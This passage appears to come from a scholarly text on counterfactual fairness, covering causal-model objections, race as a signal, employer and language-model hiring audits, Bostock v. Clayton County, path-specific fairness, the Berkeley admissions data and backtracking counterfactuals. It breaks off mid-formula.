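Suppose again that the bank's system uses only income and approves anyone who earns at least $60,000. If different ancestry or a different upbringing would have raised Nora's salary to $62,000, the statement is true on either of those readings. If we change only her looks or her name, it is false, because her income is still $40,000 and the system refuses her.

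In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) responds to the common objection that nobody can change a person's race by arguing that, in many contexts, there are too many distinct ways to intervene, each with different effects. One philosopher imagined altering a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. Even if that made sense, it would be the wrong test of whether an employer discriminated against a job candidate last week, because a whole life as a person of another race would change so much that she might never have applied. Naming the intervention removes the ambiguity, but Weinberger regards this as only a first step, since one must also defend the chosen intervention as a suitable test for discrimination.

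The same ambiguity arises with sex. Weinberger discusses an example from a 2020 article by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman married to a man, but not if he had been a woman married to a woman. Which comparison to use depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination, not on more facts about the man.

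### Modularity and why an intervention needs it

Some critics think there is a more basic problem than ambiguity. They question modularity, the assumption that each equation in a causal model represents a separate mechanism that we could change without changing the others. The three-step method depends on this assumption. For example, the salary model's figure of $62,000 for a male Nora is correct only if men still earn $22,000 more after we change her sex.

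Modularity also lets a researcher separate one route of influence from another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Pearl represents the case with two equations:

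Department = f(Sex)

Admission = g(Sex, Department)

To isolate the direct effect of sex, we imagine everyone applying to the mathematics department and compare admissions when every form is marked "male" with admissions when every form is marked "female". This works only if forcing people into mathematics does not change the function g.

### The constitution objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and race meet this condition. They distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones, which hold between a thing and what makes it what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later, whereas two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom bonded together constitute a water molecule rather than cause it.

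Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose a diagram has a node labelled "Catholic" with arrows to effects such as attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that we could have all Catholics attend a Saturday service at a temple instead of Mass, and the category would keep its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake because these practices and beliefs together make up Catholicism. If we change them, we may get a different category with different effects.

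They argue that sex, as a social status, works the same way. Part of what being a man or a woman means in our society is that more men than women apply to mathematics departments and that people associate mathematics with men. A model that equalises applications but leaves "sex" otherwise untouched therefore describes a society in which sex means something else. They see no reason to think we can learn from admissions in that society whether admissions in ours are discriminatory.

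Their argument that sex is more than a bodily trait starts from what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but this isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. It would become that kind of wrong if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a type. So if we think sex discrimination is a special wrong, we already take sex to include such social patterns.

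Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had made this argument about race a year earlier. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white makeup and a banker gives him $50,000 without collateral. She grants that an experimenter can get round the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but objects that we can't coherently describe two people who are identical except for race, because race has shaped their medical care, neighbourhoods and schooling since before birth. She compares isolating the effect of race to measuring the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after removing history, institutions, language and culture.

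The objection seems strongest against interventions on a whole population, such as sending men and women to mathematics departments in equal numbers. Counterfactual fairness changes one person at a time. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a person can be Catholic without attending Mass, and that this doesn't change what Catholicism is. Likewise, imagining Nora as a man need not change how the labour market pays men and women, so the salary equation can still hold. The 2017 definition also lets everything downstream of the attribute change with it, so we don't have to isolate sex from its effects.

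Counterfactual fairness does require background variables that Nora would share with her counterfactual self, and here the objection still has force. In the law school study, Kusner and colleagues needed a quantity called "knowledge" that was independent of race and sex. If race has shaped nearly everything about a student, it is unclear what knowledge would be left after removing its influence, or whether there is a single right answer. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no test for deciding which features are constitutive, and they say explicitly that they are not settling whether papal infallibility is part of Catholicism. An auditor who accepts their argument would still not know whether to treat a postcode or a job title as part of race or as one of its effects.

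### Which theories of race the criterion can accept

Kasirzadeh and Smart approach the problem by asking what race would have to be for counterfactual fairness to make sense. They consider three kinds of theory:

- Biological essentialists divide people into a small number of groups by inherited features such as skin colour and hair texture.
- Skeptics hold that no such division has a scientific basis and that races do not exist.
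- Constructivists agree that race is not biological, but hold that history and power have created racial categories that we need to keep talking about in order to fight injustice.

Kasirzadeh and Smart rule out skepticism because the criterion requires us to change something that skeptics say doesn't exist. They argue that constructivism doesn't fit the criterion either, because constructivists keep the concept of race for a political purpose and "arguably" one can't vary it separately from that purpose. That leaves essentialism as perhaps the only theory that fits, and they reject it as scientifically outdated and likely to reinforce the associations that injustice produced.

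The step about constructivism is the weakest. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Original paintings cost far more than nearly indistinguishable forgeries purely because of how our society values art. Yet there is little doubt that authenticity affects price, and we can sensibly ask what a painting would have sold for if it had been a forgery. So a status can depend on social convention and still support counterfactuals. Weinberger admits that what makes someone count as a member of a race is much less clear than what makes a painting authentic.

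The argument from skepticism also works only on some readings of "a different race." Surnames exist whether or not races do, so a skeptic can still ask what the bank would have done with a different surname on the form. Kasirzadeh and Smart's argument still gives auditors a reason to state what they mean by race before they change it, and their paper includes a table of questions to help them do this.

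### Race as many interventions or as perception

Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, a variable such as race translates complex events into a single symbol, and an idealised intervention on it is "a notational shortcut" for a combination of more specific interventions. Each of these might be doable, though nobody could carry out all of them together. For Nora, they might include changing her parents, her school district and her looks.

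They cite a 2014 commentary by Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour titled *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Kohler-Hausmann says it discusses the conditions under which race and sex can count as causes even if we reserve that word for interventions or events. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann list it among works holding that something can be a cause even if we can't manipulate it. This is a good answer to the complaint that we can't change Nora's race, but the constitution objection doesn't rest on that complaint. The shortcut A ← a′ also hides the choice among readings, because it doesn't specify which interventions it abbreviates.

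Kusner and colleagues suggest that experiments that change names on job applications intervene on only one aspect of race, which they call "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race, so we must first settle what race is. That requirement seems too demanding for an audit of a particular classifier, because we can find out how the bank's program responds to a surname just by changing the surname and running the program.

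The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin developed the idea of perceived race in 2011. They focused on the decision-maker rather than the applicant, and treated the experiment as starting when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race. Everything earlier, including the applicant's schooling, then counts as fixed. They acknowledged that this depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) write that this has become the predominant view in causal inference, and that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic.

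Weinberger agrees that an audit tests what would have happened if the employer had thought the applicant was of a different race. But perceived race can't simply replace race in a causal model. If past discrimination denied a candidate the chance to gain qualifications, how a recruiter perceives her race today does not explain why she lacks them.

### Race as a bundle or as a signal

In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks". The bundle includes name, neighbourhood and dialect, and a researcher can change one while leaving the others alone. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this assumes each part would have the same effects whatever happened to the rest. The assumption is false if race has its effects because of how the parts fit together.

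Weinberger objects instead that calling a name a part of race doesn't explain why a researcher testing for racial discrimination replaces a name that employers associate with Black applicants with one they associate with white applicants. On Weinberger's account, the name is a signal S of the racial category C. The researcher sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different, and observes whether the outcome Y changes. The applicant remains Black, but changing the name tests whether race affects the outcome through what the employer learns from the name.

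This account also covers experiments in which nobody changes an individual's apparent race. A 2006 study compared police traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity by day would therefore be evidence that officers take race into account.

Weinberger answers Kohler-Hausmann with one of her own examples. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the social hierarchy. Weinberger agrees, but notes that putting a cape on a commoner would still be a good way to find out whether people on the sidewalk treat Royals differently.

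The two are closer on audits than this exchange suggests. Kohler-Hausmann says that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, they do so because we share a moral conviction that people with the same credentials should receive the same treatment, not because the study has isolated race. The signal account seems to describe what the experimenter does better than hers, and her point explains why we care about the result.

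### Employers and language models

Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest experiment of this kind on American employers, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. They assigned names and other characteristics at random.

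Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 percent of the average rate for Black names. The gap varied widely among companies, and the 20 percent of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected no more than about 5 percent of these to be false positives. Employers contacted men and women at the same average rate, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women.

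In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted this design to language models, which some employers now use to screen applicants. They gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles, matched to 6,006 real job postings. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

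GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, close to the gap among human employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

These averages don't tell us how often a name changed a decision, which matters for a criterion about individuals. Gao and colleagues also counted the pairs in which the two applicants received different answers:

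| Model | Average gap, in percentage points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1,396 (5.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 in favour of Black names | 3,643 (15.2%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 547 (2.3%) |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white applicant got the interview in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs produces the 2.12-point gap. The remaining split pairs cancel out in the average, which is the kind of problem that led Kusner and colleagues to reject criteria based on averages. Every later model, including those with no significant gap, gave the two applicants different answers in at least 547 pairs, and Gemma-4-31B had the fewest such splits. Some of these splits may reflect the particular names rather than race. The race comparison had no pairs with two white names,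 which would have shown how often a model gives different answers when only the name changes.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They compared names across groups and question formats in 36 planned tests, and no difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But they could not exclude small differences, and they used only twelve basic profiles in each area. When models ranked candidates side by side, being listed first mattered about as much as any demographic difference. So whether a model would have decided differently with another name can also depend on how the auditor asks it to decide.

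### What a name signals besides race

All these results depend on the assumption that employers and models respond to the race a name suggests and not to something else about the name. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 names. On average, respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. Even when respondents knew a person's degree, they placed people with Black names in a lower class, although the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

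Names also differ in how clearly they signal race. In a survey experiment, Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like Jalen and Nia, while less educated Black mothers more often choose names like DaShawn and Tanisha. A researcher who picks the clearest racial signals may therefore also pick names that suggest a lower social class.

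Other researchers have defended the method. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, tested the assumption with detailed public records and an audit that used many aliases. Crabtree and colleagues list this paper among studies suggesting that class signals do not influence people's responses. The two findings may be compatible, because people who guess someone's class when a survey asks them to might not act on such guesses when they answer a letter or read an application.

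Suppose, though, that an employer rejects Tanisha because he assumes she grew up poor. If we want to know the effect of race apart from class, this assumption confounds the result, and we should choose names that suggest the same class. Kohler-Hausmann would say that such assumptions are part of what race means in the United States. In her example, an employer may value a high school diploma less from a Black applicant because he assumes she attended a worse school, so he reads two identical résumés differently. "Had she had a white name" therefore itself has at least two readings, depending on whether the assumptions about class change along with the name.

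### What a name swap leaves unchanged

Even if names signaled race perfectly, swapping them would answer only the narrowest of the four questions about Nora. The researchers gave the fictitious applicants in each pair the same education and work history. The 2.1-point gap is therefore strong evidence about how employers treat applicants with given credentials, but no evidence about how race affected real applicants' chances of gaining them.

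A name swap may also leave other signals of race in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites findings that models make racist decisions from dialect alone, and that the prose of a résumé can reveal the writer's demographic group even after identifying details are removed. If a real applicant's cover letter still suggests her background, changing the name at the top may have little effect.

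The earlier example of a lender that scores applicants by X = A + U shows how far the narrow question can diverge from the 2017 criterion. Here, the entry for group membership is treated as the equivalent of a name. A swap test changes that entry and keeps the score the same, while the 2017 criterion changes the group and recalculates the score. The table gives the share of applicants in each group whose decision changes.

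| Rule | Change the group entry only | Change the group and recalculate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Blind: accept if X > 1 | 0% | About 34% |
| Adjusted: accept if X − A > 0 | About 34% | 0% |

The adjusted rule fails the swap test for the applicant from group 0 with a score of 0.6. Her adjusted score is also 0.6, so the lender accepts her. If we change only her group entry, her adjusted score becomes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and the lender rejects her. An auditor who relied on swapping would pass the blind rule and fail the adjusted one, while an auditor who applied the 2017 definition to this model would do the reverse.

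## Choosing what to hold fixed

Gerald Bostock worked for Clayton County, Georgia, as a child welfare advocate for ten years. The county fired him soon after he joined a gay softball league. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to fire anyone "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that an employer who fires someone merely for being gay or transgender violates Title VII.

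Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion rests on a counterfactual. Sex is a "but-for" cause of a firing if the firing would not have happened but for the employee's sex. To find out, Gorsuch wrote, we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Suppose an employer fires all gay staff and nobody else. We can compare a gay man with either of two women:

| Employee | What she shares with him | What the employer does |
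|---|---|---|
| Man attracted to men | (the actual employee) | Fires him |
| Woman attracted to men | Attraction to men | Keeps her |
| Woman attracted to women | Being gay | Fires her |

The majority compared the man with the woman who is attracted to men. The employer punishes him for an attraction it tolerates in her, so his sex affected the decision. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, as the labour-law blog OnLabor summarises it, objected that this man and this woman differ in sexual orientation as well as in sex. If we compare him with the gay woman instead, orientation is held fixed and the employer makes the same decision.

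Being gay means being attracted to one's own sex, so we cannot change a man's sex without also changing either whom he is attracted to or whether he is gay. We can describe every employee in the example by sex and attraction, or just as well by sex and orientation, and changing only the man's sex gives a different woman under each description. The same problem arises in the case of Aimee Stephens, which the Court decided together with Bostock's. A funeral home fired her after she announced that she would live as a woman. An employee whom everyone had regarded as female from birth could have lived as a woman and kept the job, but she would not have been transgender.

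The justices could agree on the meaning of "sex" and still reach different answers. The majority accepted, for the sake of argument, the employers' view that in 1964 the word referred only to biological distinctions between male and female. It held attraction fixed largely because of precedent. In an earlier case, a company had refused to hire women with young children, although it favoured women over men overall. The company could accurately have called this a policy about motherhood, but that was not a defence. "Motherhood" combines sex with parenthood, and to see whether sex matters we have to hold parenthood fixed and compare mothers with fathers. By the same reasoning, "homosexuality" combines sex with attraction. The majority also held that an employer can't defend itself by treating men and women equally harshly as groups, because Title VII protects individuals.

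The majority and Alito also disagreed about an employer who rejects everyone who ticks a box marked "homosexual" without learning their sex. The majority thought this rule still depends on sex. Alito replied that even if applicants must consider their own sex before ticking the box, the employer need not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting separately, relied on ordinary meaning, arguing that people would normally say such an employee lost his job for being gay, not for being a man. The majority accepted that the employees might well put it that way in conversation, but held that conversational conventions do not control the legal test. So "he would have kept his job if he had been a woman" can be true in an American court and false in an ordinary conversation about the same firing. The but-for test alone doesn't determine which of the two women to compare him with, so courts rely on precedents,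 which settle the question only for the law they interpret.

### One applicant and two interventions

The lender from earlier faces the same choice. Its applicants have scores X = A + U, where A is their group and U their background. The blind rule accepts an applicant if X > 1, and the adjusted rule accepts one if X − A > 0. Our applicant is from group 0 and has a score of 0.6. If we set her group to 1 and let her score change with it, the blind rule fails the fairness test and the adjusted rule passes. If we instead hold her score at 0.6, which has the same effect as changing only the group entry in her file, the blind rule passes and the adjusted rule fails, although the model, the applicant and the rules are the same.

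In this model, if a higher score never hurts an applicant, the only rules that pass both tests for everyone are to accept everyone or to reject everyone. Write d(a, x) for the lender's decision about a member of group a with score x. To pass with the score held fixed, a rule must satisfy d(0, x) = d(1, x) for every score, so it ignores the group and we can write d(x). To pass when the score changes with the group, it must also satisfy d(x) = d(x + 1), so someone who scores 0.6 gets the same decision as people who score 1.6, 2.6 and so on. Because a higher score never hurts, everyone with a score in between must get that decision too. A lender that wants to use the score therefore has to decide which test matters. Particular applicants can still pass both. For example, the blind rule accepts a member of group 0 with a score of 1.5 whichever way we imagine her in group 1.

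We can also hold part of the score fixed. Suppose that 0.3 points of the gap between the groups come from differences in schooling and 0.7 from biased marking, and that we hold schooling fixed. Our applicant's score in group 1 is then 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and the blind rule fails. If biased marking accounts for only 0.3 points, her score is 0.9 and the rule passes. The rule fails for her when the part of the gap that we don't hold fixed exceeds 0.4 points.

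### Fair and unfair paths

Several methods require the auditor to state which influences of the protected attribute are acceptable. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed one in 2017. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the causal graph contains a path from the protected attribute to the decision that doesn't pass through a resolving variable. For instance, if we accept the effect of schooling on scores, we mark schooling as resolving, and the path from group to schooling to score no longer counts against the lender.

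Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, in 2018, and Silvia Chiappa, in 2019, attached the judgment to whole paths. Let M be a variable on a fair path. In the simplest case, we work out the decision that a person would get if we changed the protected attribute from a to a′ but left M at the value it has under a:

Ŷ(a′, M(a))

The decision then depends on the attribute's new value along the unfair paths and its old value along the fair path. Nabi and Shpitser limit the attribute's average effect along the unfair paths across a population. Chiappa asks whether each individual would have received the same decision. If every path is unfair, no M keeps its original value, and the criterion reduces to the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness.

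In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) give an example in which gender affects a loan decision through the applicant's salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. We might allow the lender to consider salary but not a perception of reliability that varies with gender. To study one path, we fix the variables on the other at their actual values, so an auditor looking for the unfair influence would hold salary fixed and let perceived reliability change.

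Halpern and Pass use this practice in a general definition of cause. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both happened and there is some true fact C such that, had A been false and C still true, B would not have happened. The definition requires only one such fact. So if we may choose "he is attracted to men" as C, Bostock's sex was a cause of his firing, even though holding "he is gay" fixed would have given a different result. But the definition doesn't specify which facts are eligible, and someone who agrees with Alito could try to exclude facts about attraction.

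We also have to decide how to treat a path that nobody has labelled. With resolving variables, a path counts as unfair unless we excuse it. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, describes another notion from Kilbertus and colleagues, in which a path is fair unless it runs through a proxy, a variable that stands in for the protected attribute, such as a name. An auditor who forgets to classify an applicant's postcode would count its influence as discrimination under the first approach and overlook it under the second.

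Beigang argues that some paths must be acceptable. In his example, a transport department predicts people's accident rates from their measured driving ability and uses the predictions to issue licences. A severe visual impairment is a protected disability that reduces driving ability. If we imagine an impaired applicant without the impairment and let their driving ability change accordingly, the prediction changes too, so the department violates counterfactual fairness. Most people would nevertheless call its policy fair. The violation disappears if we hold driving ability fixed.

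Beigang's own proposal avoids labelling paths. It requires only that the protected attribute affect the prediction no more than it affects the outcome. This works for driving, where the impairment causes accidents, but less well where discrimination causes the outcome. If prejudiced employers make some graduates less successful, a university that admits students based on accurate predictions of success would meet this requirement, even though the employers' prejudice would then affect who is admitted.

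### Berkeley admissions

Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the standard example for path-specific fairness. In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the men were admitted at a higher overall rate. When Peter Bickel and colleagues held the department fixed in their 1975 analysis, they found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees. On this view, the path from sex through department to admission is fair, or at least not the committees' fault, and only a direct path from sex to admission would be unfair.

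Public records for the six largest departments show how much this choice matters. The last column gives the number of women each department would have admitted at the men's rate.

| Department | Women who applied | Women admitted | Expected at the men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 89 | 67 |
| B | 25 | 17 | 16 |
| C | 593 | 202 | 219 |
| D | 375 | 131 | 124 |
| E | 393 | 94 | 109 |
| F | 341 | 24 | 20 |
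| Total | 1,835 | 557 | 555 |

If all these women had been men who applied to the same departments, the university would have admitted about 555 of them instead of the 557 it did admit. If they had also applied to departments in the same proportions as men, it would have admitted about 817, at the men's overall rate of 44.5 percent. The estimates assume that no hidden factor influences both choice of department and admission.

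*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 2017 definition implies demographic parity in this case, so the admissions violate the definition. Kusner and colleagues had anticipated this problem and included a path-dependent version of their definition in an appendix, motivated by the Berkeley case.

The totals of 557 and 555 also hide differences between departments. Department A admitted 22 more women than it would have at the men's rate, while C and E together admitted 32 fewer. Bhadane and colleagues point out that an average direct effect can be zero because one department favours men and another favours women. They therefore propose a stricter counterfactual test, in which changing an applicant's sex should never change the decision once we set the department.

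A more serious objection is that comparing men and women who chose the same department is not the same as setting everyone's department by intervention. In objecting to Bickel's analysis, the statistician William Kruskal argued that something like an applicant's state of residence might influence both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Technical skill could also influence both. For example, if only exceptionally well-prepared women applied to department A, an unbiased committee might admit them at a much higher rate than men, and equal rates would be a sign of bias.

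Once we allow for such hidden factors, we can infer very little from the records. Bhadane and colleagues reproduce a formula for the largest and smallest direct effects compatible with the data. For department A, these range from 84 percentage points against women to 80 points in their favour. They also tested whether the records could have come from a process in which sex has no direct effect. The records passed the test easily, but a process with a direct effect could also have produced them. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data. So an auditor who declares the path through departments fair still has to determine whether sex directly affected admission, and may be unable to do so.

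### Two kinds of comparator

In discrimination cases, the choice of what to hold fixed often appears as a choice of comparator, the real or imagined person with whom we compare the person alleging discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two kinds:

- A *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") comparator belongs to the other group but closely resembles the complainant in every other recorded respect.
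- A *mutatis mutandis* ("with the appropriate adjustments") comparator has the record that the complainant would have had without the effects of the protected attribute.

They illustrate the difference with a university that grants tenure purely by number of publications. It denies tenure to Clara, a mother who has published 12 papers. Mike has also published 12 papers and doesn't get tenure either, so a comparison with him defeats her claim. But research suggests that motherhood reduces academics' publications in a way that fatherhood doesn't. If we adjust for this, the right comparator may be Vincent, who has published 18 papers and has tenure, and a comparison with him supports her claim. For our loan applicant, the *ceteris paribus* comparator is a member of group 1 with a score of 0.6, and the *mutatis mutandis* comparator is one with a score of 1.6.

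Alvarez and Ruggieri write the first condition as d(x, x′) ≤ ε, meaning the comparator's record x′ is within a small distance ε of the complainant's record x. For the second, they use a model g to compute the complainant's counterfactual record and then look for someone whose record is close to that, written as d(g(x, a), x′) ≤ ε. Both conditions require someone to decide how much a difference in grades counts against a difference in test scores, and the second also requires a causal model.

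They tried both methods on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. An imaginary law school admits applicants when a weighted sum of their college grades and LSAT scores exceeds a cutoff. For each non-white applicant, a program found the most similar non-white applicants and the most similar white applicants, and flagged a case of discrimination if the school rejected significantly more of the non-white group. It then repeated the test using the white applicants most similar to the applicant's counterfactual record. They ran a similar comparison of women with men.

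| Comparison | Applicants in each set | Cases, *ceteris paribus* | Cases, *mutatis mutandis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 25 | 40 (1.1%) | 296 (8.4%) |
| Race | 500 | 108 (3.1%) | 605 (17.3%) |
| Sex | 25 | 117 (1.2%) | 106 (1.1%) |
| Sex | 500 | 492 (5.2%) | 605 (6.3%) |

For race, the adjusted comparator produces five to eight times as many cases as the other kind. For sex, the two kinds give similar results, though the adjusted comparator produces slightly fewer cases with the smallest sets.

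The imaginary school looks only at grades and scores, so two applicants with identical grades and scores always receive the same decision, and exact matching would find no cases. The *ceteris paribus* cases in the table arise because the program accepts approximate matches, which also helps explain why there are more of them with larger sets. The other column depends on an assumed set of equations for how race and sex affect grades and scores. Alvarez and Ruggieri regard the *ceteris paribus* comparator as useful for detecting direct discrimination and the other as a target for a fairer society. They do not claim that either is correct in general.

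### Backtracking counterfactuals

All the methods so far intervene on the protected attribute. Backtracking keeps every equation and changes the background conditions instead. In the earlier example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, with X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃, the actual background values were U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1, and intervening to set Y to 3 gave Z = 3. If we backtrack, the equation Y = X + U₂ still holds, so X and U₂ must add up to 3 instead of 2. There are infinitely many ways to arrange this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues work through three of them, leaving U₃ at −1:

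| What accounts for the change in Y | X | U₂ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only U₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 |
| Only X | 2 | 1 | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 3 − 1 = 3.5 |

A higher X raises Z both directly and through Y, so the more of the change we attribute to X, the higher Z becomes.

*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) gives an example in which the two readings contradict each other. A stop signal in a factory halts two production lines. Would line B have kept running if line A had? If someone had overridden line A by hand, the signal would still have halted line B. But if line A had kept running because there was no stop signal, line B would have kept running too. Liu and colleagues accept both answers, and say the choice depends on whether we are asking about an outside manipulation or a different history under the same mechanisms.

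In the same way, "had Nora earned $62,000" has more than one reading in our earlier salary model, where men earn $22,000 more than women with the same background. If we intervene on her salary, she is still a woman. If we backtrack, she might have earned $62,000 because she was a man, or because her background was worth another $22,000. "Had Nora been a man" is simpler, because sex's only cause in the model is its own background variable. Backtracking therefore gives the same salary as intervening, provided the rest of her background stays the same. Backtracking matters most when we suppose a change further downstream, such as in her salary or the bank's decision.

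The usual semantics for counterfactuals discourages backtracking, and Lewis's ranking does so by giving priority to a long stretch of unchanged history. People, however, sometimes backtrack. In experiments cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues, Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues found in 2013 that people were more likely to backtrack when asked explicitly about the causes of a counterfactual event, and that most did not when asked directly about its effects. Lance Rips and Brian Edwards found in the same year that people decide whether to backtrack by working out how the supposed event would most likely have come about, based on the context, the exact wording and how deterministic the mechanism is.

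A 2014 study by Han and colleagues suggested that people prefer to backtrack exactly when doing so makes the counterfactual true. If that is right, someone's agreement with a statement like "the bank would have approved her if she had been a man" is weak evidence about what they would hold fixed, because they may pick the reading that makes the statement true.

Backtracking needs less causal knowledge than intervening. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking counterfactuals if they produce the same observable values from every setting of the background variables. For example, the equations X = U and Y = X give the same backtracking counterfactuals as Y = U and X = Y, although X causes Y in the first model and Y causes X in the second. This makes backtracking useful when we know how variables vary together but not what causes what. For the same reason,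 backtracking counterfactuals alone can't show whether group membership lowers people's scores or merely shares a cause with them.

### Opportunity and effort

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use backtracking to avoid changing anyone's race or sex. They instead suppose that the decision had been different and ask what else about the person would have had to be different. Because they keep every equation in place, they don't need to assume modularity.

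Their method holds fixed the background variables a person can't change, such as age. In the simplest version, it draws new values for the variables a person can change from the whole population. The auditor also chooses an "opportunity set", the characteristics that represent someone's chances of getting a particular decision. A person's counterfactual opportunity is the distribution of these characteristics across the imagined situations in which the decision is different. The effort required is the distance between the person's actual characteristics and that distribution.

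In one hiring example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but only qualified people in the minority group. A minority applicant can get the job only by being qualified, while a majority applicant can get it either by being qualified or by belonging to the majority. We can say this without asking what the minority applicant would have been like as a member of the majority.

We can also apply these measures to our lender. Suppose applicants can change their background U but not their group, and let U be the opportunity set. Under the blind rule, a member of group 0 needs U above 1 and a member of group 1 needs U above 0, so their opportunities differ. Under the adjusted rule, everyone needs U above 0. We can measure effort as the difference between the average U of rejected applicants and the average U in the situations where the lender accepts them. This is about 1.8 points for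 group 0 and 1.6 for group 1 under the blind rule, and 1.6 for both under the adjusted rule.

Now let the score X be the opportunity set instead. The table also includes a lender that tosses a coin for each applicant.

| Rule | Equal opportunity if it means U | Equal opportunity if it means X |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No |
| Adjusted | Yes | No |
| Coin toss | Yes | No |

The coin toss fails in the last column because members of group 1 have higher scores on average, including in the situations where the coin favours them. Bynum and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. In one simulation, older and younger applicants had unequal access to a qualification. When the opportunity set included that qualification, no predictor, not even a random one, met their standard of equal opportunity. With the law school data, a random predictor, two ordinary ones and a counterfactually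 fair one all failed when the opportunity set included the LSAT score itself.

Bynum and colleagues conclude that in such cases we would have to change the process that led to the unequal qualifications. That may be good social policy, but it makes the measure hard to use in an audit. A coin toss gives everyone the same chance, so if it fails the measure, the cause is a difference between the groups of applicants, not a fault in the classifier. The auditor can avoid this by deciding that the inequality is morally acceptable and leaving the qualification out of the opportunity set, which is much the same decision as calling a path fair. With these measures, the auditor doesn't have to say what it means to change someone's race, but still has to decide which differences between people count.

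### How similar the imagined background must be

Backtracking also requires a way to choose among the many backgrounds that would produce the supposed change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a "backtracking conditional", P_B(U* | U), which is the probability of each alternative background U* given the actual background U. They describe it as a measure of similarity between worlds and leave the choice of measure to the user.

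Their example shows how much depends on it. Suppose each alternative background value follows a normal distribution centred on the actual value, with variance σ₁² for U₁ and σ₂² for U₂. A large variance means that we think of that variable as easy to change. Let r = σ₁²/σ₂². The average answer for Z is then:

3 + r/(1 + r)

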